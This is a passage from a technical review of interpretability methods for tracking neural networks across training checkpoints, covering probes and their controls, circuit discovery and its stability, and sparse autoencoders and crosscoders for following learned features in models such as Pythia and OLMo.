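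A single-layer classifier of clothing pictures suggests why, because its weights can be displayed as images. The weights began as noise and turned into recognisable garments, close to the average picture of each class. Later, as training corrected the network's remaining errors on unusual pictures, the garments became distorted. Schneider argues that outputs based on class averages carry more information about a picture's appearance than outputs tuned to difficult cases.

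In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2024) found the same three phases in deeper networks on four image datasets. The phases were clearest near the output and not noticeable near the input. Their proof is limited to a single-layer network and simplified data in which each input feature is active for only one class.

They also tested whether the lost detail matters. They froze a classifier at different points in training and fitted a linear classifier for another task to its activations. Accuracy on the new task tended to peak around when the reconstruction error was lowest, well before the original classifier reached its best accuracy. A rising reconstruction error can therefore be a sign that a network is becoming less useful for other tasks, but it is not evidence of a problem with the original task.

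### Input recoverability

These decoders reconstruct the original picture, so an error at one layer may come from any layer before it. Spiridonov and colleagues instead measure how much of its *own* input a convolutional layer preserves. For each small patch $X$ that the layer reads, a linear decoder produces a reconstruction $\hat X$ from the layer's output, and the score on held-out patches is

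$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(X, \hat X)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

They applied this to nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, recoverability was nearly perfect at the start of the network and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine.

Most of the fall also occurred with random weights, so it doesn't show that the networks had learned to discard detail. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with random ones, kept its input patches the same and refitted the decoder. Across 13 networks, including four trained on smaller photographs, the average difference between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 to +0.039.

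A better predictor of recoverability was the layer's compression ratio, which is the number of directions that hold 98% of the input's variance divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of one network had identical dimensions but compression ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. Their recoverabilities were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively, so the layer that had to compress its input least preserved the most.

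The study compared trained networks with randomly weighted ones, not successive checkpoints, but its result matters for tracking because what a decoder can recover from a layer could change when earlier layers change, even if the layer's own weights stay the same. Repeating the random-weight comparison at every checkpoint would help separate the effect of the layer's own weights from that of earlier layers.

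The scores also depend on the decoder. Spiridonov and colleagues wanted at least 80% of their test cases to show almost no improvement with a wider decoder, but only 63% did. A memorisation check with shuffled targets also missed its threshold. But the trained-minus-random difference kept its sign in 18 of 20 cases when they switched from the linear decoder to the widest one, so these differences are more reliable than the scores.

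### Redundancy and vulnerability

A decoder that reads a whole layer does not show how many neurons carry the information. Two layers could give the same score even if one would lose the label with a single neuron and the other has several copies. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure this difference for $n$ neurons $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with two ratios:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y \mid X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;Y)}$$

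where $X_{-i}$ means all the neurons except $X_i$. The redundancy $\bar r$ is the average number of neurons that can each supply a piece of the information alone. The vulnerability $\bar v$ is the average number that it can't do without. Three neurons that each copy the label have $\bar r = 3$ and $\bar v = 0$. The XOR layer $(a, b)$ has $\bar r = 0$ and $\bar v = 2$, because neither bit says anything about the label alone and both are necessary.

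These are ratios of Shannon information, so they have the same estimation problems. Gutknecht and colleagues kept the quantities finite by training networks whose activations could take only eight values. Their main network classified handwritten digits with three hidden layers of five neurons each. In ten runs, redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch. Vulnerability decreased over training in every layer and every run.

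They then tested the vulnerability scores by setting one neuron at a time to zero in the trained networks and measuring the drop in test accuracy. Zeroing neurons with higher scores tended to cause larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over all three layers and between 0.47 and 0.83 within individual layers. Common measures of a neuron's importance, such as the size of its weights, largely failed to predict the drop.

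In another experiment, they silenced one randomly chosen neuron of a layer in every forward pass during training. This cut the layer's vulnerability by a factor of about 100 and left the network's accuracy almost unchanged. Later removing a neuron from such a layer reduced test accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9% in the standard networks. The two experiments are good evidence that vulnerability measures something real in small layers, though neither tested whether a rise in vulnerability predicts a failure during training.

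The evidence is weaker for large layers. In a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 activations per layer, vulnerability was about zero in every convolutional layer throughout training. With so many activations, each training picture probably has a unique pattern even after one neuron is removed, which would give a score of zero whatever the network had learned. Layers with different structures can also have the same averages. A layer in which half the information is copied and half depends on an XOR can have $\bar r = \bar v = 1$, the same as a layer where each piece of information is in exactly one neuron.

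### Probes that compute the answer

The main objection to decoders is that a strong one may compute the answer itself, as the probe with a hidden layer does in the XOR example. In that case, a high score reflects the decoder's computation more than the layer's.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

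| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task but memorised far more. Hewitt and Liang's results favour weak probes, either linear or with very few hidden units. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

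*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disagrees with this reply and argues for using the best-performing probe available, since a weak one underestimates the information in a layer. It also criticises the control task as unlike real language, because the task always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, even though it can be a noun or a verb. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A strong probe gives a better estimate of Shannon information, while a weak one measures something closer to what the next layer can use, which is usually more relevant when tracking a network.

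Even a weak probe's score needs to be compared with its score on an untrained network. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight language models for two properties of geometric constraints. For one property, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the trained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on the same architectures with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains how this can happen. If a layer computes many nonlinear combinations of its input, a linear probe may be able to use some of them, as it can use $ab$ in the XOR example, even if the layer has learned nothing about the property.

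### Readable but unused information

Neither control shows whether the network uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers have to alter the network's internal representations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from the word vectors of the language model BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

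Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing random directions cut it to 56%. Probes could detect where phrases begin and end with 83 to 85% accuracy, about 25 points better than always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal affected word prediction.

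The result for phrase boundaries depended on the setting. When BERT predicted hidden words, as it does in training, removing the boundaries reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, somewhat more than removing the same number of random directions. This random control matters most when a property occupies many directions. To remove grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions, and deleting that many at random was enough to reduce accuracy to 12%.

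Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for a sign of use that requires no deletion. At 19 checkpoints of two Pythia language models, they measured how much of the loss gradient with respect to a layer's activations lay in the directions that a probe used for a concept. If $\pi$ is that share of the squared gradient, $k$ the number of probe directions and $d$ the width of the layer, then

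$$\text{OE} = \log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}, \qquad \text{CE} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

For example, if 0.5% of the directions receive 2% of the squared gradient, OE is 2. Subtracting the OE for a control task gives the concept energy, CE.

Concept energy first peaked before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. This is some of the better evidence that an internal measure can change before a probe's score does. However, it compares the earliest clear peak with the steepest rise, which makes concept energy more likely to come first when its curve has several peaks. The evidence is also about how models learn concepts, not about failures.

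A model can also stop using information that a probe can still read. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in the wrong order. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

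Post-training had the opposite effect on judging whether negated statements were true. In their answers, several base models did not use information that probes could read, and post-training corrected this. Probe scores could not show the improvement because they were already at or near their maximum in every model.

Laubrock then fine-tuned a model with 2,000 correctly labelled news texts added to its training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages, while the results of probes on the texts' activations changed little. Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints to find where post-training had changed the judgments. From the middle layers onward, the change was transferred by swapping activations at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, and not by swapping those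 of the text itself.

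## Tracing which components pass information to which

A probe can show that a layer holds a piece of information, but not which part of the network put it there or which part uses it next. To find out, researchers treat a transformer as a graph and score its connections. The scores change a lot between checkpoints, and it is often hard to tell whether the network's computation has changed or the difference is noise in the method.

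### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Each head takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The feed-forward (MLP) blocks do the same, but process each token's vector separately.

Since components only add to the residual stream, a head in layer 2 can directly affect one in layer 10. These connections form a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. Suppose that in some direction the stream starts at 1, one head adds 3 and another adds −2. A later head receives the total, 2, and the edge from the first head carries 3. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,581 edges in the language model Pythia-1.4b. A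 circuit is a small part of the graph that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task.

A standard test task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

### Patching an edge

Patching an edge requires a second, corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, where the right answer is "John". The researcher runs both prompts and saves the activations, then reruns the original with one change: one receiver gets one sender's value from the corrupted prompt. The change in the metric is the effect of that edge. ACDC, a widely used search program, removes every edge whose corruption changes the output by less than a set threshold.

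Tracing these connections edge by edge is slow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) estimate that it takes two forward passes per edge for each prompt. For Pythia-1.4b with 100 prompts, that is 16 million forward passes at every checkpoint.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiment with a linear estimate:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

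where $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the sender's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts and $M$ is the metric. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge at once. Suppose the sender's output is a single number that changes from 3 to 1, and the gradient at the receiver is 0.4. EAP predicts a change of $0.4 \times (1 - 3) = -0.8$, which is exactly right if the metric is a straight line with slope 0.4.

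EAP gives the wrong estimate if the metric saturates. Suppose the metric is $0.4\min(z, 2)$, which is flat above 2, and patching lowers $z$ from 3 to 1. The gradient at 3 is 0, so EAP predicts no change, but the metric actually falls from 0.8 to 0.4. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the two runs. The gradient is 0 between 3 and 2 and 0.4 between 2 and 1, so the average is 0.2 and the score is $0.2 \times (-2) = -0.4$, which matches the actual change.

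A common version of EAP-IG moves the *input* in even steps, but the sender's output may not move evenly. If the output falls from 3 to 2 in the first quarter of the path and from 2 to 1 in the rest, the average gradient is 0.3 and the score is −0.6. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, fix this by multiplying each gradient by the change in the output at that step, which gives $0 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times (-1) = -0.4$ again. When they drew new prompts for the same task, circuits from their method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

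### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid corrupted prompts altogether. Their method runs the model once, starts from the final vector that produces the prediction, and works down through the layers. Each vector $y$ on the way is a sum of incoming vectors $z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and the importance of each one depends on how close it is to the sum:

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}, \qquad p_j = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

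where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $(4, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ add up to $(3, 1)$, their values of $p$ are 2, 1 and 0, so their importances are 67%, 33% and 0%. The method keeps the edges above a threshold, such as 3%, and repeats the step from the nodes they lead to. On 50 IOI examples it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

In GPT-2 small, the routes for IOI consisted largely of heads that patching had already identified, plus several that were active on almost every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed these generic heads by subtracting the routes for contrasting prompts.

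They also found that the choice of contrast matters. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The standard corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01, but the heads important for the original prompt stayed important for this one, presumably because the model still needs a later year. When 00 was used instead, the heads known from patching became less important, so the circuit that patching identifies depends on what the researcher chose to hold constant.

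For tracking, the method's main advantage is that it works on any reference input, even one with no natural corrupted version. Its weakness is that importance measures a vector's share of a sum, not its effect on the answer. In the example above, $(-1, 0)$ scores zero even if it prevents a mistake by cancelling part of $(4, 0)$. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the routes alongside patching to compare how models process English and Chinese, and noted that the routes tend to be larger and to contain more generic components.

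### Attribution graphs built with LRP

A single LRP pass scores every token's vector at every layer, but does not show how much of a vector's relevance came from each vector in the next layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* recovers these edges between vectors by propagating each vector's relevance back one layer separately. It runs many of these computations in one batch, then discards the weakest nodes and edges. This efficiency matters because the agent transcripts in the study average about 12,000 tokens.

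One of its cases shows what a graph can add to scores on the input. A user told Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have produced an opening double bracket as its next token, but it wrote "First", the next word of the user's prompt. The prompt's bracket tokens had substantial relevance in favour of the correct answer, yet the logit for "First" was 5.25 higher.

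In the graph, the relevance of "First" and of the bracket grew at similar rates through the lower layers. At layer 16, the bracket's relevance jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First", as relevance from earlier words such as "brackets" flowed into it. After that, "First" made large contributions to the final position in layers 18, 20 and 23, while the bracket did so only in layers 22 and 24, and "First" ended up ahead.

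This suggests that the middle layers had gathered enough evidence for the right answer but later layers outweighed it. To test this, one could remove the contributions of "First" at layers 18, 20 and 23 and see whether the model opens the bracket. Building the graph at several checkpoints could also show when in training the late layers began to favour the wrong token. The study's experiment on Olmo-3 checkpoints compared only the scores of input tokens.

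### Circuits over 300 billion tokens

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for the circuits that perform four simple tasks, including IOI and greater-than, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each of the 154 published checkpoints, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

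The IOI circuit has three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, S-inhibition heads steer later heads away from that name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Copy-suppression heads also help by lowering the score of the repeated name. Name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. Detecting them would therefore give at best a short warning, and it would be of a new ability rather than a failure.

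Individual heads kept changing roles after the circuit had formed, though performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. In Pythia-160m, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Late in training, a head in layer 5 that continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost this function just as a head in layer 11 gained it.

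Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring how much each step still depended on the expected type of head. They divided the effect of disabling those heads by the effect of disabling every component that could feed the same step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no dramatic shifts when heads changed roles. Monitoring individual heads would therefore have flagged repeated changes while the model kept solving the task in much the same way. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports a similar result in circuits that are still forming, where the highest-ranked heads changed but the relation between their roles did not.

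Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks, which allow more than one algorithm, may behave differently. Their evidence comes from a single family of models.

Other checkpoint studies have found less stability, though they measured different things. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each prompt and calculated what fraction of it consisted of components shared by at least half of the prompts. In OLMo-2-1B, this fraction was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of pretraining. The model's accuracy on the tasks was around chance for most of that time, so much of this trend comes from circuits for tasks the model could not do.

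*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining a finished model on text similar to its original data. The overlap between the model's new and original circuits for recalling facts fell sharply within the first epoch and kept falling, which the paper offers as an explanation for the model's unstable learning and forgetting of facts. It used EAP-IG, an approximate method. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) also used EAP-IG, and notes that exact interventions would take too much computation for many concepts at many checkpoints. The choice is reasonable, but it is unclear how much of a fall in overlap comes from the approximation.

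### Heads that emerge in post-training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to follow the mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and, separately, through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They extracted a circuit every 100 steps on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They called a head emergent if it was in the new circuit but not in the original model's.

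Fine-tuning added many emergent heads. About half had appeared by step 100, and most lasted until the end. GRPO added fewer, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and removes those that don't help.

They tested how important such heads are by switching off about five to ten at a time in two finished models trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024 and on AMC, an easier competition.

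| Heads switched off | AIME, 1.5B model | AMC, 1.5B model | AIME, 7B model | AMC, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

These results are only weak evidence that the emergent heads are important. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem. On AMC, switching off the original heads lowered the smaller model's score more than switching off the emergent ones. In the 7B model, switching off any of the three groups raised the AIME score.

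Switching off about ten of the heads that emerged in fine-tuning had a much larger effect: scores fell sharply on every benchmark, often close to zero. But the smaller distilled model also scored zero with the trivia heads switched off, so a collapse in scores doesn't show that the missing heads were specific to mathematical reasoning. Park and colleagues also took heads from an early GRPO checkpoint and changed their strength in the original model. Amplifying them by 30% raised the score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 60, and halving their strength raised it to 63. It is hard to explain with a simple account of what these heads do why both changes helped.

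The definition of an emergent head may also include some heads because the text changed, not because the weights did. For the post-trained model, the clean text was the beginning of a reasoning model's answer and the corrupted text was the original model's answer. For the original model, the two were swapped.

### Changed circuits and changed computations

Jaccard overlap, the usual measure for comparing two circuits, is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Before concluding from a low overlap that training has changed the computation, a developer needs to know how low it can fall when the weights don't change. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to produce D. They ran ACDC on inputs made of words from different frequency bands, three times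 per band, drawing new words each time.

| Model | Overlap within a frequency band | Overlap between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

An overlap of 0.385 is far above chance, because the circuits in Pythia-1.4b contained about 2.8% of the edges, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.014. But the 0.385 figure also means that an overlap of 0.4 between two checkpoints of this model would be no evidence of change.

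The circuits for rare and common words looked slightly different, and Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether they also worked differently. They took the edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency band and added them to the edges common to all bands. This improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. They also trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. So the failure to find a difference for word frequency probably isn't due to insensitive tests, although the tests could have missed differences at particular token positions or within a component.

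Méloux and colleagues found comparable instability in EAP-IG. They resampled the prompts 100 times for each of three models and three tasks, and the circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Part of the variation is real, since an edge matters more for some prompts than for others. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

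Both groups found that circuits were less stable in larger models, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that larger models' circuits changed less between checkpoints. The results may differ because Tigges and colleagues compared circuits by the overlap of their nodes, and two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

Using the same reference inputs at every checkpoint removes the variation from resampling, but it can hide how fragile a circuit is, because a tiny change in the weights can push borderline edges over the threshold. It is better to extract several circuits at each checkpoint from different samples, then compare how much circuits from different checkpoints overlap with how much circuits from the same checkpoint do. A developer can then test the edges selected at the earlier checkpoint in the later model. If they still reproduce most of its performance,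 the computation has probably not changed much.

Averaging over more prompts can also help. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in vision transformers became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew. Averaging over differently worded prompts is riskier, because Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used almost completely separate circuits for two groups of sentence templates in a subject-verb agreement task. An average over both groups would not describe either circuit, so a checkpoint study should analyse the groups separately.

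More elaborate remedies exist. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if it is selected reliably across many random deletions. Its circuits had an average overlap of 0.973 between seeds on 100 image classes. The procedure guarantees much of this stability by leaving out borderline cases, so the figure is weak evidence that the circuits are correct. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components without corrupted prompts, using the gradient directions that paraphrases of the same prompt share. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses extra training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and its circuits had overlaps of 0.53 to 0.83 between seeds. This method is less suitable for monitoring because it alters the network under study.

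A stable circuit can still be too coarse to be informative. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses an LRP signal in place of the gradient. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. Switching off a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than switching off another task's circuit. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit were shared by at least half of the prompts. Tracking whole heads and blocks could therefore miss a change in one task, while tracking neurons would require many more prompts to tell a change from noise.

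Sometimes a changed circuit does mean a changed computation. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. A network can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or by working out which training chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities. Both methods work for the training chains, but only counting works for new ones.

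With an intermediate number of training chains, the networks first learned to count and later switched to recall. Each strategy had a circuit suited to it. For counting, the second attention layer picked out earlier occurrences of the current state, while for recall it pooled information from across the sequence. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the switch independently by comparing the networks' predictions with those of ideal counting and recall strategies. The training loss kept falling throughout, so by that measure alone the networks seemed to be improving even as they stopped using a general method. The loss on sequences from new chains also shows the switch, so tracking the circuit would give an earlier warning only if the attention patterns changed first.

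## Following learned features from one checkpoint to the next

Whole heads and blocks can be too coarse to show a change in how the network performs one task. The learned feature is a finer unit, a pattern inside the network that responds to a property of the input, such as the presence of a plural noun. To follow a feature through training, a researcher has to decide which feature at step 20,000 continues a given feature from step 10,000.

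A single neuron is easy to find at each checkpoint because it keeps its place in the layer, but its role can change, and it may have several roles at once. Many researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. These directions rotate during training, and the programs that find them list them in an arbitrary order, so a direction can't be followed by its position in the list. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, note that even two runs of such a program on the same activations can find different features.

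### Sparse autoencoders

The usual program is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a long list. It computes an activation $f_i$ for each feature, then adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in those amounts:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b' + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder vectors $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ (each of length 1) and the constants to minimise

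$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\Big]$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but holds three concepts, with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The second and third concepts both set the first neuron to −0.5, so its value doesn't distinguish them. An autoencoder can separate all three concepts if each encoder vector equals its feature's direction and the constants are zero. For the vector $(1, 0)$, the three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing the negative ones with zero leaves only the first feature active. Likewise, each of the other two directions activates only its own feature.

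This arrangement, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, is called superposition. Its drawback is interference. If the first two concepts occur together, the vector is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the autoencoder recovers each at half strength. This is tolerable if the concepts rarely occur together.

### A chain of autoencoders

In SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, every checkpoint gets its own autoencoder with the objective above, but each one starts from the finished weights of the one before:

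$$\theta_k = \text{minimise } \mathcal L(\theta; X_k) \text{ starting from } \theta_{k-1}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the autoencoder's weights and $X_k$ for the activations at checkpoint $k$. Feature 4,000 at one checkpoint then counts as the continuation of feature 4,000 at the previous one. The head start also saves computation. In an example on Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens and the later ones 5 to 15 million each.

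The justification is that a single training step can move an activation by at most $\eta LG$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradient and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast activations change with the weights. But over $n$ steps the limit grows to $n\eta LG$, and the later checkpoints in that example were 5,000 steps apart. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that features can merge, or change meaning while keeping the same number, and they describe SAE-Track as a tool for study that doesn't enforce strict tracking.

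Features for a single token, such as "century", were present from the first checkpoint, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. One feature initially responded to "firm" in both senses, as in "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end of training, the examples that activated it most strongly all referred to companies. Training resolved this feature's ambiguity, although another feature may have come to represent the other sense.

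Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, like attribution maps, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Even a random transformer gives each token its own starting vector, which is probably enough for an autoencoder to find a "century" feature.

To measure how far a feature had formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activated it most at the final checkpoint. For each earlier checkpoint, they computed how similar the network's activations on those inputs were to one another, using random inputs as a baseline. The similarity rose smoothly for most features. Because the measure depends on the final checkpoint, a developer can't compute it during a run, and it leaves out any feature that formed and then disappeared.

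The smooth rise could also have been a side effect of the chain, since early features might fill the list and leave little room for later ones. Xu and colleagues checked this by running the chain backwards from the final checkpoint and found the same overall pattern. This supports the trend but doesn't show that any particular feature remained the same feature across checkpoints.

The direction representing a feature often kept changing after the feature's meaning had stabilized. Persona vectors, which are directions that represent character traits, may therefore need refitting at each checkpoint, as probes do.

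### One set of features for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether by learning a single list of features for several checkpoints. It receives the activations $x_c$ for the same token at every checkpoint $c$, computes one activation per feature, and reconstructs each checkpoint's vector with a separate set of directions:

$$f_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c e_i^c\cdot x_c + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = b^c + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^c$$

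$$\mathcal L = \sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat x_c\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert$$

A feature is absent at a checkpoint if its direction there has a length near zero. The direction can rotate freely between checkpoints, but all checkpoints share the same activation $f_i$. So a feature whose triggers change, like the one for "firm", would probably have to appear as two features, one that fades and one that grows.

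Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They wanted to know when each feature starts to matter for making verbs agree with their subjects, as in choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". For each feature and checkpoint, they used integrated gradients to estimate how much setting the feature to zero would shift the model towards the wrong verb. This is the feature's indirect effect, IE. The relative indirect effect divides it among the checkpoints:

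$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{\big(|\text{IE}_i^{1}|,\; |\text{IE}_i^{2}|,\; |\text{IE}_i^{3}|\big)}{|\text{IE}_i^{1}| + |\text{IE}_i^{2}| + |\text{IE}_i^{3}|}$$

Feature 10523 in Pythia responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Its relative indirect effect on agreement was 0.02 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion. The paper lists the feature as specific to the second checkpoint, which seems too strong because 30% of its effect is at the third.

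Like the shares in an attribution profile, these numbers leave out the size and sign of the effects. A feature that helped agreement at one checkpoint and harmed it equally at another would score 0.5 at both.

Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, then stayed roughly flat while the features kept changing. Early features often detected fragments of words, such as "-ans", and later ones detected grammatical groups, such as prepositions. Many of the most influential features mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens or mainly at 286 billion. A change in the features behind a skill is therefore poor evidence that the skill is at risk.

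Bayazit and colleagues checked the estimates by zeroing the ten most influential features for each task, one at a time. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, the relative indirect effect had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the measured effects, compared with only 0.32 for an older measure, the relative length of the feature's directions. The gap was usually smaller, and in a few OLMo comparisons the older measure did slightly better.

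Crosscoders have more trouble when checkpoints are far apart. One symptom is dead features, which never activate on the validation data. None of the 16,384 features were dead in a crosscoder for OLMo at 2 and 4 billion training tokens, but 425 (2.6%) were dead in one for 33 billion and about 3 trillion tokens. A Pythia crosscoder for 4 and 286 billion tokens had only nine, so the number of dead features depends on more than the ratio between the two token counts. A larger concern is that the crosscoder misses part of the activations, and changes in that part would go unnoticed. Replacing the activations of Pythia's last checkpoint with their reconstructions raised the loss by about 0.5 nats (the unit of the loss $-\ln p$).

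SAE-Track is more convenient while a model is still training, because each new checkpoint requires only one more short round of SAE training. A crosscoder would have to be retrained with the new checkpoint included, which takes 6 to 12 hours on one processor for two or three checkpoints of a model this size.

### Matching features by what activates them

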